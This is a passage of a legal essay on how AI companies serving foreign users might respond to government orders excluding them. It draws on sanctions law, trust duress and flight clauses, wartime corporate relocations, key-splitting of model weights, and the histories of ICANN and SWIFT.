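A recent case may widen the excuse. A Russian fertiliser company and its Swiss parent claimed €212 million from two European banks that had guaranteed a construction contract. *Foreign illegality and English courts* (Ostendorf, 2025) explains that the judge excused the banks because they would have had to pay in the European Union, whose sanctions forbade it. The judge added that he would have refused to enforce the guarantees even if payment had been due in Russia, because the breach of European law was so serious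 and bank staff risked prison. Ostendorf thought this second reason conflicted with earlier cases, including Cockerill's. *EuroChem Can Appeal €212M Bond Ruling Over EU Sanctions* (Beaver, 2025) reports that EuroChem, the Russian company's group, obtained permission to appeal. If the second reason stands, a steward could escape liability for breaking a promise it had to perform entirely in Nairobi.

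### The duty to ask for a licence

A company that wants to rely on a foreign ban must usually try to get permission first. In Cockerill's case, Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, owed money to a bank in Puerto Rico and blamed American sanctions for its failure to pay. It had not applied for an American licence, and its barrister called getting one "totally unrealistic". Cockerill replied that this was not evidence. PDVSA had to show that an application would have failed, and it could not do so.

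She relied on a wartime case about 25 tonnes of butter beans. The British government had banned imports without a licence, and the seller's only attempt to get one was a casual enquiry after the delivery date. The judge held the seller liable because nothing suggested that officials would have refused a licence. Under the same rule, UniCredit, a German bank, later could not use American sanctions as an excuse because it had not made reasonable efforts to get an American licence, according to Global Sanctions' *UK Supreme Court judgment in Celestial Aviation appeal* (2026).

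This rule helps excluded foreigners who have a contract under English law for a steward's services. The steward must plead their case in Washington or pay them if it does not. People who rely only on a steward's promise to humanity have no such contract, so they cannot use the rule.

Courts are more lenient toward those who obey an order when their own state issued it. In the UK Supreme Court's *UniCredit Bank GmbH, London Branch v Constitution Aircraft Leasing (Ireland) 3 Ltd* (2026), Irish companies had leased aircraft to Russian airlines, and UniCredit's London branch had guaranteed payments to them. After Russia invaded Ukraine, British sanctions delayed those payments. The Irish companies argued that the delay hurt them and put no pressure on Russia. The judges held that the sanctions applied anyway. They thought Parliament had deliberately made them broad, and that the officials who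 issue licences could judge the public interest better than a bank could. UniCredit paid once it had its licences, but owed no interest for the delay.

The judges also held that British sanctions law protects anyone who withholds payment in the reasonable belief that sanctions require it, even if the belief is wrong. America's main sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, has a similar protection. Under the Act, compliance is a "full acquittance and discharge" of the obligation, and nobody is liable "in any court" for acting in good faith. An American court would consider itself bound by that provision, although an English court in 1987 did not.

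These protections encourage companies to refuse too many people. Suppose a steward's lawyers see a 30 per cent chance that a ban on Kenya also covers a Kenyan nurse working in Uganda. She pays $500 a year, and serving her unlawfully could bring a $1 million fine. The expected fine is $300,000, so the steward will turn her away even though the ban probably does not cover her.

### When a trust's terms become illegal

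In law, supervening illegality occurs when a duty that was lawful at the start becomes unlawful to perform. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Trusts (1959), a summary of the law that American courts often follow, sets out the consequences for trustees. A trustee has no duty to comply with a term of the trust that is illegal or impossible. He must not comply with a term he knows is illegal if doing so would be a serious crime or would put the beneficiary's interest at unreasonable risk.

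The excuse covers only the forbidden act, and only while the ban lasts. If a two-year ban stops the grandmother's trustee from paying Ada's school abroad, he must still pay Tomas's $5,000 a year. He should set aside the $60,000 that Ada's schooling would have cost and resume payments when the ban ends. Since Ada cannot get those two years back, he should also check whether the trust lets him pay for a tutor in the meantime.

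A private trust ends if its whole purpose becomes illegal or impossible. A trust only for fees at one foreign school would fail under a permanent ban, and the money would normally return to the grandmother or her heirs. A court can often prevent this by changing the terms. The Restatement (Third) allows changes when circumstances she did not foresee would defeat her purpose, so a judge might let the trustee pay for a school for deaf children in the home country. She could also have included clauses to resist such a ban or move the trust abroad, but most trusts have none.

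Charitable trusts survive more easily, through a doctrine called cy pres ("as near as possible"). If a charity's purpose becomes unlawful or impossible, a court can substitute a similar one. The charity continues, but the people it was serving may lose its help. The chemist Robert Boyle left money to charity in 1691, and his executors used part of it to educate Native American students at a college in Virginia. After American independence, the English Court of Chancery ended the college's funding, and the money went to a society for converting enslaved people in the British West Indies, so people under British rule replaced the charity's foreign beneficiaries.

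A court could treat a promise to humanity the same way. If an order excluded one small country, nearly all of the purpose could still be carried out. Even if an order confined a model to the United States, excluding 96 per cent of the world's people, a judge could still find that serving the remaining 4 per cent was as near as possible to what the founders wanted. Trust law sets no minimum share of the world's people that a trust must serve to count as a trust for humanity.

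### What happens to a blocked share

Sanctions may also target the beneficiary herself. If the US government had blocked the property of residents of Ada's country, the trustee could not pay her without a licence. He would normally have to put money due to her into a blocked, interest-bearing account. The money would still be hers, and she could collect it if the government lifted the sanctions.

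Wartime laws went further than blocking a beneficiary's payments, which only delays them. Under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, an American official called the Alien Property Custodian could take over an enemy's interest in a trust, so the trustee paid him instead of a niece in Germany. A beneficiary whose share was seized might never get it back. After the Second World War, Congress refused to return most of the German and Japanese property the government had seized, and used proceeds from it to compensate Americans for war losses.

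Neither method works well for an AI service. A trustee can keep $60,000 for Ada, but a steward cannot store two years of answers for doctors in Nairobi. It can hold their prepaid fees or promise them computing time later, but that will not help the patients the doctors treated without the model.

### Directors who break the law for a good cause

Most AI stewards act through companies, and company law is stricter about illegal orders than a founder's statement of purpose might suggest. In *Metro Communication* (2004), a dispute about alleged bribes to Brazilian officials, the Delaware judge Leo Strine wrote that directors may not run a company illegally even if they believe that doing so will be profitable. He repeated the point in *Massey Energy* (2011), writing that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." In that case, which followed an explosion that killed 29 coal miners, stockholders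 alleged that Massey's directors had knowingly let managers flout safety law.

When directors knowingly break the law, Delaware treats it as disloyalty to the company, not as poor judgment, because the state grants charters only for lawful business. A company's charter can protect directors from personally paying damages for carelessness, but not for a knowing violation. If they defied an export order and the company paid a $300 million fine, stockholders could sue them for the money.

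Strine's reason does not depend on the motive for breaking the law. It therefore applies to a steward that unlawfully kept foreign hospitals running, although a defender of civil disobedience could object that the steward would be protecting people, whereas Massey was accused of endangering miners for profit. A public benefit corporation is still a Delaware corporation, so its directors may weigh humanity's interests only among lawful choices. OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission on safety and security does not change this. Directors can still contest an order in court, act on an honest and well-advised view that it does not cover a customer, or resign.

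### Who judges what benefits foreigners

A steward might ask a court to consider how much an order harms people abroad. *McGovern v Attorney-General* (1982) suggests that an English judge would be reluctant to do so. Amnesty International had set up a trust whose aims included securing the release of people imprisoned for their beliefs. Mr Justice Slade held that it was not a charity, partly because it sought to change foreign governments' laws and decisions. He thought an English court had no adequate way to judge whether such changes would benefit the foreign public, and that trying to judge this might damage Britain's relations with the country concerned.

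The case does not stop charities from helping foreigners, and a court could easily see that a hospital benefits from better software. The difficulty comes when a government says that the same software would strengthen a hostile army. A judge who cannot weigh a change in foreign law is unlikely to weigh the benefit to foreign patients against that claim. The UniCredit judges likewise left wider considerations to public authorities.

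American law is more welcoming to charities that seek legal change, but it also keeps state courts out of foreign policy. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the US Supreme Court ruled for an heir in East Germany and struck down Oregon's use of a law that could deny inheritances to people in communist countries. State judges had been using such laws to criticise foreign governments, and the Court considered foreign policy the federal government's business. The same principle would make it hard for Delaware's attorney general to argue in a state court that humanity needs a service the federal government has banned.

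### Carrying out an order to exclude one country

Suppose the US government tells a steward to stop serving Kenya, where 40 hospitals use its model. Trust and contract law suggest what an impartial steward should do next, and in what order, though no statute lists these steps.

The steward should first check the order's authority and scope. A telephone call from an official may not be legally binding, so the steward should ask for the legal basis in writing. It also needs to know whether the ban covers people in Kenya, Kenyan citizens everywhere or Kenyan-owned companies. If it is unclear whether the ban covers the nurse in Uganda, the steward should ask officials before turning her away, because trust law does not excuse a refusal that the order did not require.

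The company should then seek directions or review. A trustee can ask a court for directions, and one who follows them in good faith will normally escape liability. A company has no equivalent procedure for its mission, but it can sue over the order and apply for a licence, though it will usually have to obey in the meantime. Under Lord Justice Millett's rule against holding back, it should argue for the Kenyan hospitals as hard as it would for American ones.

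Obeying means doing the least that the order requires. If the order allows a 30-day wind-down, the affected hospitals should get all 30 days, and hospitals in other countries should keep their service. Anthropic could not act this narrowly in June 2026 because it had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign. A steward that learns in advance where its customers are can protect more of them from a broad shutdown, but this knowledge also makes it easier for a government to exclude people by nationality.

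While the ban lasts, the steward should preserve the hospitals' position. It can keep their records and settings, and hold their prepaid fees separately if it is not allowed to refund them. If they used 2 per cent of its computing power, it can lend that capacity to others on terms that let it take the capacity back.

The steward should also tell the hospitals what has happened and why, if the law allows, so that they can find another supplier or apply for a licence themselves. If the order includes a gag, the steward may still be able to challenge the gag in court. It should at least avoid giving a false reason, such as a technical fault.

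When the order ends, the steward's duty to serve resumes. The steward should restore service to the 40 hospitals at once, and any further delay needs a separate reason. Wanting to please officials is not a valid reason, because the trust's terms do not include it. A trustee who had withheld Ada's money would owe her the missed payments, so the steward has a good reason to offer the hospitals extra computing time if they can still use it.

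Domestic trust law excuses a steward that takes all these steps, but it does not protect the hospitals, which go without the model for as long as the ban lasts. If one of them spends $200,000 on a replacement, it cannot recover the money from a steward that merely obeyed the ban unless it has a contract that a foreign court is willing to enforce, as the Libyans had.

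## Trust clauses that resist compulsion or move the trust abroad

Trust law excuses a trustee who obeys his government, but a founder who foresees a hostile order can try to take the decision to obey away from the trustee. A duress clause requires trustees to ignore any instruction that a court or government forced someone to give. A flight clause moves the trust to another country or trustee when a stated threat occurs. Lawyers often put both in one deed, usually for rich people who fear their creditors.

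Suppose Ada and Tomas's grandmother had appointed two trustees, one at home and one in Dublin, and a protector, who oversees the trustees and can replace them. The government bans payments to Ada's school, and a court orders the home trustee to bring the fund back from Ireland. If the protector certifies that this order is an "event of duress" under the trust deed, the home trustee automatically loses his post, the Dublin trustee becomes the fund's only legal owner, and Irish law governs the trust. The home trustee still writes to Dublin for the money, as the court ordered, but the Dublin trustee ignores the letter and pays the school.

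A court in the home state can order a protector who lives there to certify that no event of duress has occurred, but nobody there can stop a protector who lives abroad from calling an ordinary tax bill an event of duress.

### Why the Andersons and Stephan Lawrence went to jail

Denyse and Michael Anderson ran an American telemarketing firm that sold investors a share of the profits from products advertised on late-night television. The products hardly sold, and the scheme apparently paid earlier investors with later investors' money. The firm kept an estimated $6.3 million in commissions, according to *FTC v. Affordable Media, LLC* (1999), a judgment of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Andersons had a trust in the Cook Islands, a Pacific state, and were its trustees together with a local company, AsiaCiti.

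In April 1998 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, sued the Andersons, and a judge ordered them to bring their foreign assets home. They faxed AsiaCiti an instruction to return the money. AsiaCiti replied that the order was an event of duress, removed the Andersons as trustees and refused to return the money. The deed defined such an event to include any court order, anywhere in the world, that in the protector's opinion might restrict the trustees' use of the money. The Andersons told the judge that they could do no more.

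Inability to comply is normally a defence to civil contempt, which courts use to make people obey, not to punish them. But the Andersons were also the trust's protectors. Under the deed, their written certificate settled whether an event of duress had occurred, so they could have certified to AsiaCiti that none had. When the Commission revealed this, they immediately tried to resign as protectors, which the appeals judges took as a sign that they knew they were still in control. They had also drawn more than $1 million from the trust to pay their taxes.

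The judge sent the couple to jail in June 1998 and released them in December, still in contempt. The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding because the couple had not proved that compliance was impossible. The court left open whether impossibility would excuse people who had arranged it themselves.

The clause may have protected the money better than it protected the Andersons. The Commission had to sue AsiaCiti in the Cook Islands, in a case that ended in 2002 when the company handed over $1.2 million, according to Alper Law's *FTC v. Affordable Media Case Analysis*. That was about 4.5 per cent of the $26.6 million judgment against the couple.

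Stephan Lawrence, an options trader in Florida, stayed in jail much longer. In January 1991 he put about $7 million into an offshore trust, two months before arbitrators ordered him to pay $20.4 million. Within weeks he moved its governing law from Jersey to Mauritius, according to a court decision on Casemine. Later amendments added a duress clause and barred him from ever benefiting, but he kept the power to appoint trustees, who could have made him a beneficiary again. After he went bankrupt, a court ordered him to hand over the money, jailed him in October 1999 and fined him $10,000 a day.

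Lawrence said he had tried to appoint his bankruptcy trustee to run the trust, but the existing trustees had ignored him. The Eleventh Circuit held in *In Re Stephan Jay Lawrence* (2002) that he still controlled the trust, and that even if he did not, a person who causes his own inability to obey cannot use it as a defence. It told the lower court to review his detention regularly, because imprisonment for civil contempt "cannot last forever". He spent more than six years in prison, according to Alper Law's *Lawrence v. Goldberg*.

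An AI steward would have a better case than Lawrence in one respect, because it would be protecting other people. The court refused to enforce Lawrence's duress clause against creditors because he had set up the trust for his own benefit. But the rule about causing one's own inability to comply applies no matter who benefits, so executives who added a flight clause and then relied on it could also go to jail.

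The stewards' best defence would be to have given up control completely, long before any dispute. In one tax case, a judge declined to hold Arline Grant in contempt after trustees abroad refused her requests for money. An AI company would find it hard to give up that much control, since few investors would put billions into a business whose managers could not recover its main asset.

### How Philips prepared for an invasion

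Companies have also used these devices against an invading army. In 1939 Philips, the Dutch maker of light bulbs and radios, thought Germany might occupy the Netherlands and use the head office to control the company's foreign businesses. *Anton Philips 1874-1951* (Metze, 2004) describes the trust Philips created in Britain on 1 May that year. In normal times the directors in Eindhoven managed the British and Commonwealth businesses, and the trustees had only formal duties. If a "specified event", such as a war, stopped the directors from managing freely, the trustees would take full control for the shareholders' benefit. Shareholders in enemy or occupied territory could claim nothing. A second trust, in Connecticut, received almost $18 million in assets.

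The trusts also protected Philips from the countries where it took refuge. A company lawyer had warned that if Germany occupied the Netherlands, Britain would confiscate Philips's British factories as enemy property. A British trustee made that less likely, but officials in London still distrusted Philips over its dealings with Germany. In early 1940 the company's president, Frans Otten, had great difficulty getting permission to bring assets into Britain.

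Philips also asked the Dutch government for a law that would let companies move their legal seat within the kingdom. Queen Wilhelmina signed it on 26 April 1940, two weeks before the invasion. British destroyers took three of the four managing directors to England, and the company moved its seat to Curaçao, a Dutch colony in the Caribbean. Time reported that the two trusts and the Curaçao company made a net profit of $1.5 million in 1944.

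The company did not get its factories or most of its staff out. German paratroopers seized a bridge that the company's lorries needed to cross, and the plan to move machinery to the west of the country failed within a day. The fourth managing director, Frits Philips, a nephew of the company's founder, stayed behind, ignored the change of seat and told the Germans that he was the only managing director left. He and Otten quarrelled for more than a year over who ran the subsidiaries in neutral countries.

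In 1942 Frits asked for two million guilders to buy exit visas for about 200 Jewish employees and their families. Otten refused because the payment would have gone to the enemy, and the Dutch, British and American governments later took the same position. The trusts had kept money from the Germans, as Philips intended, but the directors abroad now had to consider their hosts' war aims and would not use the money to help the employees in most danger.

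The Dutch seat law still existed decades later. According to *Transfer of Statutory Seat Within the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2008), a company in the Netherlands Antilles could use it in a war, an immediate danger of war or a revolution, if the Minister of Justice approved. A government has good reason to let a company escape invaders, but an American AI steward might need to escape its own government's orders, and that government would have little reason to approve the move.

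### The Czechoslovak gold

Jan Willem Beyen chaired the meeting in April 1939 at which Philips's directors explained their plans for the trusts. He was also president of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which serves central banks. A few weeks earlier, the BIS had obeyed the kind of instruction that a trustee must ignore under a duress clause.

German troops occupied Prague on 15 March. Three days later the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, sent an official who threatened the directors of the Czechoslovak National Bank with death unless they signed orders to transfer gold. One order told the BIS to move about 23 tonnes from its Czechoslovak account in London to the Reichsbank's account, and the BIS did so. Quinn (2013) reported that the gold was then worth £5.6 million, and that £4 million of it went to banks in the Netherlands and Belgium and the rest was sold in London.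 In its own history, the BIS calls this the most controversial of its difficult decisions in that period and says the order came "as it later transpired, under duress".

The officials in Basel may not have known about the death threats, but they knew that a foreign army had taken Prague. A duress clause could have suspended all instructions from any central bank under occupation, without requiring proof that its directors had been threatened. It would sometimes have blocked an honest instruction, but the BIS could have carried that out later, whereas the transfer was much harder to undo. According to Michalek's *The Tripartite Commission and the Czechoslovak Monetary Gold*, Czechoslovakia lost more than 45 tonnes of gold in all and did not physically recover its share of what the Allies found until 1982.

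### What an AI steward could move

RISC-V International maintains RISC-V, an open standard that lists the basic instructions a computer chip can carry out, so that anyone may design compatible chips. Its predecessor was a foundation chartered in Delaware. Members outside the United States worried that a trade dispute could cut them off, and in 2020 the organisation became a Swiss association, before anyone had ordered it to do anything.

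RISC-V's move to Switzerland was easy because its main asset is a set of published documents, but its American members remained subject to American law. In 2023 several members of Congress asked the government to restrict Americans from working with Chinese companies on the standard. The government could do this without any power over the Swiss association.

An AI steward could also set up a new company in Switzerland, appoint directors who live in several countries and give people abroad the keys to its encrypted models, but these steps have limits. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before it agrees to move its headquarters. A flight clause in Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could transfer the trust's special stock to trustees in Geneva, but they could still elect only some of the directors of a Delaware company.

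The steward could not easily move what it needs to run and improve a model. A data centre for advanced AI can use as much electricity as a city and takes years to build, and its chips may need an export licence. Engineers have families and mortgages, and many would stay behind, as Philips's workers did. American engineers who did leave would still be subject to some American laws because of their citizenship. Similarly, the founders of Manus remained within Beijing's power after moving their company to Singapore.

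A model's weights are easier to carry. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a drive smaller than a paperback. But sending them abroad may be a controlled export. The Biden administration's licence rule for weights no longer exists, yet Commerce could impose a new requirement by private letter, as it did for Claude. American export rules generally exempt technology that a company sends abroad with strong end-to-end encryption, but handing over the keys can require a licence. The deemed export rule could also cover giving unencrypted weights to a foreign colleague in California.

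A flight clause triggered by an order may therefore move the weights too late. Lutnick's letter took effect on a Friday evening, and a steward that responded by sending the weights to Zurich would have committed the offence he had warned about. To stay within the law, it would have had to place encrypted copies and keys abroad before a licence was required.

### How many keyholders a state must reach

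A steward can divide the key to an encrypted model among several people so that no one can unlock it alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two holders should be able to recover it. The steward draws a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and gives each holder a different point on the line. Countless lines pass through any one point, so a single holder cannot work out the key. Two holders can draw the line through their points and see where it crosses the axis. If three holders must agree, the steward uses a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that prevents a single share from revealing anything about the key.

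Suppose a key has *n* holders, *k* of them must agree to release it, and a state can compel *h* of them. The state can force the key's release if *h* is at least *k*. It can block release if *h* exceeds *n* − *k*, because fewer than *k* holders are then beyond its reach.

| Holders the state can compel | If 3 of 5 must agree | If 4 of 5 must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Can do neither | Can do neither |
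| 2 | Can do neither | Can block release |
| 3 | Can force or block release | Can block release |
| 4 or 5 | Can force or block release | Can force or block release |

If a model has five holders, requiring four of them to agree to its release instead of three makes it harder for a state to seize but easier to deny to foreigners. When *k* of *n* holders must agree, a state needs *k* holders to force release and *n* − *k* + 1 to block it. These numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so only adding holders can raise both. With five holders, a state needs three to force release and three to block it if three must agree, or four and two if four must agree. With seven holders, four of whom must agree, it needs four to do either.

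If two of the five holders live in the United States, Washington gains nothing by compelling them under the 3-of-5 rule but can block decisions under the 4-of-5 rule. A steward that fears another denial order should therefore prefer 3 of 5. It also has to spread out the other three holders, because if all three live in the European Union and the EU can compel them, Washington's power passes to Brussels. Placing two holders in the United States, two in the EU and one in Kenya would avoid this unless Washington and Brussels acted together.

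The 3-of-5 rule also protects better against accidents, since the steward can lose two shares and still recover the key, compared with only one under the 4-of-5 rule.

Splitting a key gives each holder a more honest defence than the Andersons had. If a court in San Francisco demands the whole key from someone who has one share, she can hand over her share and truthfully say that she has no more. But if she had the power to replace the other holders, she would be in Lawrence's position. The company's executives would be less safe, because they chose to split the key.

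Splitting the key protects only a locked copy. When the holders unlock the model to serve a hospital, its weights sit in the memory of computers in a data centre, and the state where those computers are located can order the operator to copy the weights or switch off the machines. Engineers who work on the model every day also need an unlocked copy, and if that copy is in California, the federal government can obtain the weights without the keyholders. The method would work best for a reserve copy that the steward could run on computers in another country.

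### Limits that would keep the steward under the law

The Andersons' clause protected them from people their firm had helped cheat. A steward could use the same wording to escape a safety recall or an order to compensate a hospital whose computers its model had broken into. An organisation that can leave whenever a judge rules against it is accountable to nobody, which is as dangerous for people abroad as it is for Americans.

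A narrower trigger could answer much of this objection. The Andersons' trigger covered almost any court order affecting the money, and they decided whether it applied. A steward's trigger could cover only an order that denies service to people because of their nationality or country, without finding that they pose a particular risk and without restricting similar customers at home. The steward would still have to obey an order to withdraw an unsafe model from everyone, a warrant for one suspect's records, or a judgment for damages.

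The June 2026 order would probably have met this definition, since it covered Belgian hospitals and exempted American ones. The government would have replied that the jailbreak made the order a safety order. The government and the steward each have an interest in the result, so neither should decide who is right. The founders could have a panel of retired judges from several countries hear both sides, decide, and publish its reasons.

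The panel might not see secret evidence, so the clause could give the government the benefit of the doubt at first. The steward might have to obey for 60 days while challenging the order in court. The clause would then take effect only if the ban continued and the panel found no good reason for it. The June order ended after 18 days, so this version would not have helped anyone that order cut off. A shorter delay would help more of the people cut off, but would give officials less time to deal with a real emergency.

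A gag order could stop the steward's directors from telling the panel anything, so the panel should be able to act on facts outsiders can see, such as every user in Kenya losing access on the same day. The clause should also name the destination in advance and require it to have independent courts and a regulator willing to supervise the steward. Creditors should be able to bring their claims there, which the Cook Islands made difficult for the Andersons' investors.

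Even a narrow clause could provoke the government it is meant to restrain. American directors may not knowingly break the law, so the clause would have to work through people abroad who already held encrypted copies of the weights and the keys to them. Officials who learned of this could restrict the weights before the trigger occurred, or take over the developer. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk over two contract terms, and a plan to take the model out of the country would alarm it more. The steward could first seek its home state's agreement to the clause, as Philips did with its seat law, but a government is unlikely to accept a trigger that its own orders might set off.

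## ICANN and SWIFT as global services under national law

ICANN and SWIFT have served most of the world for decades without a flight clause. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a Californian non-profit that coordinates internet addresses. SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between more than 11,000 banks and other institutions. Both claim to be neutral, and both have had to exclude people because of their country. Neither could easily leave its home state in a crisis, so any protection for its foreign users had to come from the nature of its work or from others' dependence on it.

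### The end of American oversight in 2016

Every device on the internet has a numerical address, and the domain name system lets people type a name instead. If someone in Nairobi looks up example.ir and her internet provider has no recent record of the site, the provider's computers query a root server to find the servers for .ir, Iran's country domain. Those servers, which Iranians run, then direct her to the site. The root servers all use the same list of domain endings, the root zone file. If someone deleted .ir from it, Iranian websites would keep running, but most people would soon be unable to reach them by name.

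ICANN chooses who runs each internet domain ending, such as .com. Until 2016 it did this under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which had to approve each change before Verisign, an American company, entered it in the master file of these endings. The government called its role "largely symbolic", but it could block a change by withholding approval.

In 2014 the US government announced that it would give up this role. *Restraining ICANN* (Pérez Fernández, 2023) describes the alternatives others proposed. Russia and China wanted a United Nations agency to take over, some Argentinian and Iranian officials wanted ICANN to leave the United States, and a group of mostly Indian associations wanted to split it between several countries. The US government ruled out any replacement led by governments and insisted that ICANN stay. Senator Ted Cruz thought even this went too far, because rival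 states might take the US government's place.

ICANN's contract with the US government ended on 1 October 2016. ICANN can now change the root file without US approval, and a body drawn from its constituent groups, including governments, can dismiss its board. But ICANN is still a Californian corporation, so the United States can still make laws that it must obey.

### How American sanctions affect domain names

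American sanctions bar ICANN from providing most services to residents of sanctioned countries without a Treasury licence. Pérez Fernández explains that the sanctions don't affect country domains such as Iran's .ir, because ICANN has no contract with the people who run them and only records who they are. ICANN does need contracts with the companies that run general endings such as .com (registries) and those that sell names to the public (registrars). An Iranian company can therefore sell .ir names, but it needs American permission to become an accredited seller of .com names. Pérez Fernández found no accredited registry or registrar in Cuba, Iran or Syria, though ICANN's lists were incomplete.

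The Treasury granted general licences, which cover a whole class of dealings, for Venezuela in 2019 and Russia in 2022. Without a general licence, ICANN must apply for permission case by case. It keeps its applications confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it argues as hard for an Iranian company as for a Venezuelan one.

The United States can also act without ICANN. In 2020 and 2021, US officials seized about 120 domain names ending in .com, .org or .net, whose registries are in Virginia. The officials linked the names to Iran's Revolutionary Guards or Hezbollah, but according to Pérez Fernández, some belonged to news outlets and personal blogs with hardly any connection to either. Using a .ir name would better protect an Iranian blogger from US seizure but leave them more exposed to the Iranian government.

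Domain registrars in Slovakia, Canada and Turkey say in their terms that they will not serve people on American sanctions lists, even though American law doesn't directly bind them. They may have copied an American contract. They may also fear secondary sanctions, which punish foreigners for dealing with someone under sanctions. Some of the European cloud companies that turned away the International Criminal Court feared these too.

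In 2018, a working group of ICANN's members and users recommended that ICANN promise to apply for licences on behalf of qualified companies, tell foreign registrars that a contract with ICANN does not subject them to American sanctions, and seek general licences. The results, listed in ICANN's *Work Stream 2*, were mixed. ICANN marked the advice to foreign registrars complete in 2023. According to *WS2*, ICANN's record of the changes, ICANN now states in its application form for registrars that it "commits to seek such licenses".

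ICANN also marked as complete the recommendation to make the same promise to companies that want to run a new domain ending. Yet *Legal Compliance* (2024), ICANN's December text for the applicants' guidebook, requires applicants to acknowledge that ICANN is "under no obligation to seek such licenses". Those words were not in the June draft of the passage. Promising to seek licenses would require little of ICANN, and it would give an excluded company the protection that English contract law gives a customer, whose supplier must ask for permission before it gives up.

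General licences would help most, because they would cover everyone in a country without depending on ICANN's diligence. ICANN can request them, but only the Treasury can grant them. In September 2025 ICANN still listed its work on getting them as "in progress", with a target date of mid-2024.

### The creditors who wanted Iran's domain

American victims of terrorist attacks and their families held about $1.8 billion in unpaid judgments against Iran, Syria and North Korea. In June 2014 they asked a court in Washington to make ICANN hand over those countries' domains, .ir, .sy and .kp. They planned to sell or license the right to run each domain, and the new operator of .ir could then charge Iranians for names.

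The trial judge refused because he thought a country domain was not property that creditors could seize under local law. On appeal in *Weinstein v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (Henderson, 2016), Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented ten years later in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, assumed for the sake of argument that the domains were the three states' property. She still ruled against the creditors because the statute let judges protect people who had done nothing wrong, and she saw no way to pay the creditors without harming such people.

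She reasoned in part that ICANN could redirect queries for .ir to the creditors' computers but could not move the records of Iranian websites there. Those records were on servers abroad, and an American court had no power to make the Iranian operator give them up. After such a redirect, a doctor who looked up an Iranian hospital would have reached a server with no record of it.

She also feared that the order would "split the root". Nothing technical forces countries to use ICANN's list, so Iran could order its internet providers to ignore the change, and other countries could do the same. The same name might then lead to different websites in different countries. The creditors themselves had told the court that ICANN had its position only because "the global community allows it to play that role". Henderson thought that if a court took away three countries' domains, the rest might abandon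 ICANN.

The ruling protected Iranians only because it protected ICANN, and Henderson did not hold that Iranians had a right to their domain. The US government had supported ICANN, warning that a seizure would devastate the existing system, so the home state's executive was on the same side as the Iranians. Nobody has tested what would happen if a president ordered ICANN to delete .ir. In that case, a judge would have to weigh the same practical dangers against a claim of national security.

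### Ukraine's request to remove Russian domains

Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke Russia's country domains, help cancel the security certificates of websites using those domains, and shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg. He argued that Russian propaganda had made the war's crimes possible. Marby (2022), ICANN's chief executive, refused on 2 March in a letter reproduced in OnlineDomain's *Ukraine asks ICANN for sanctions targeting Russia. ICANN refuses!* (2022).

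Some of his reasons concerned the limits of ICANN's control, since other companies issue the certificates and independent operators run the root servers. For the domains, he cited ICANN's policy that it acts on requests from authorised people inside the country concerned and that one country cannot make requests about another's domain. He added that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" and that Russians needed the internet to find reliable information.

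The last argument is strong. Removing .ru would have cut readers off from Russian hospitals and independent journalists as well as propagandists, and Ukraine had not shown that each site did harm. A steward that judged only by risk would also have refused. But Marby was answering a foreign government that could not punish him, and his policy would have been a poor defence against a valid order from Washington. Instead of giving such an order, Washington issued the 2022 licence, which made it easier for ICANN to deal with Russian companies.

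Murphy (2022) reported on his blog Domain Incite that the commercial sellers GoDaddy, Namecheap and IONOS had restricted their Russian business without waiting for ICANN, and that a smaller seller, 101domain, had stopped accepting new Russian customers. Being refused by one of many suppliers usually does less harm than being refused by the only one. A Russian shop could buy its domain name from another seller, but it could not have replaced the root file.

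A group of researchers, engineers and three members of the European Parliament then proposed that the internet community publish its own narrow list of addresses to block, so that no single state would control the sanctions. Pérez Fernández warned that a few very active participants could gain control of the list and would be harder to remove than a government.

### SWIFT's American copy of the world's payments

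According to the Article 29 Working Party (2006), a group of the EU's data protection authorities, SWIFT stored every message for 124 days in two centres, one in the European Union and one in the United States. If one centre failed, the other still had the records. SWIFT was a Belgian company, but the American copy put its data, including messages between two European banks, within reach of American officials.

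After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury served subpoenas on SWIFT for messages that might reveal terrorist finance. SWIFT copied large batches of them into a "black box" that officials could search. SWIFT's customers could not object until June 2006, when American newspapers revealed this to the public. The Treasury confirmed in the Office of Foreign Assets Control's *Publication of U.S./EU Exchange of Letters and Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Representations* (2007) that SWIFT had acted "under compulsion".

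Europe's regulators held that SWIFT, as a Belgian company, had to follow Belgian data protection law even for its American centre. The Article 29 Working Party found no valid legal basis for sending the data there and told SWIFT and the banks to end the "illegal state of affairs". Belgium's own privacy regulator took a milder view in 2008 and closed its case against SWIFT. The American subpoenas were still valid in the United States, so Belgium and the United States each had a claim on the same records.

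SWIFT responded by opening a centre in Switzerland, and from the start of 2010 it kept messages between European banks in Europe. The Treasury could no longer get them with a subpoena to the American centre and had to negotiate with the EU. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 and accepted a revised one that took effect in August. Europol, the EU's police agency, must now check that each American request is necessary and as narrow as possible, and the Treasury may search the data only if it has grounds to suspect a link to terrorism.

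The new safeguards were weaker in practice than on paper. In 2011 Europol's data protection supervisors found that the written requests were too general to check properly, although Europol had approved all of them. Still, because SWIFT had moved some computers, a public treaty with rules that Europeans could criticise had replaced a secret demand.

### Why SWIFT cut off Iranian banks twice

In March 2012 the EU prohibited SWIFT from serving Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them. SWIFT says it cannot choose between countries' sanctions and must follow EU law because it is a Belgian company. The order came from SWIFT's home jurisdiction, but SWIFT also faced pressure from the US, where a Senate committee had approved a bill the previous month threatening it with sanctions.

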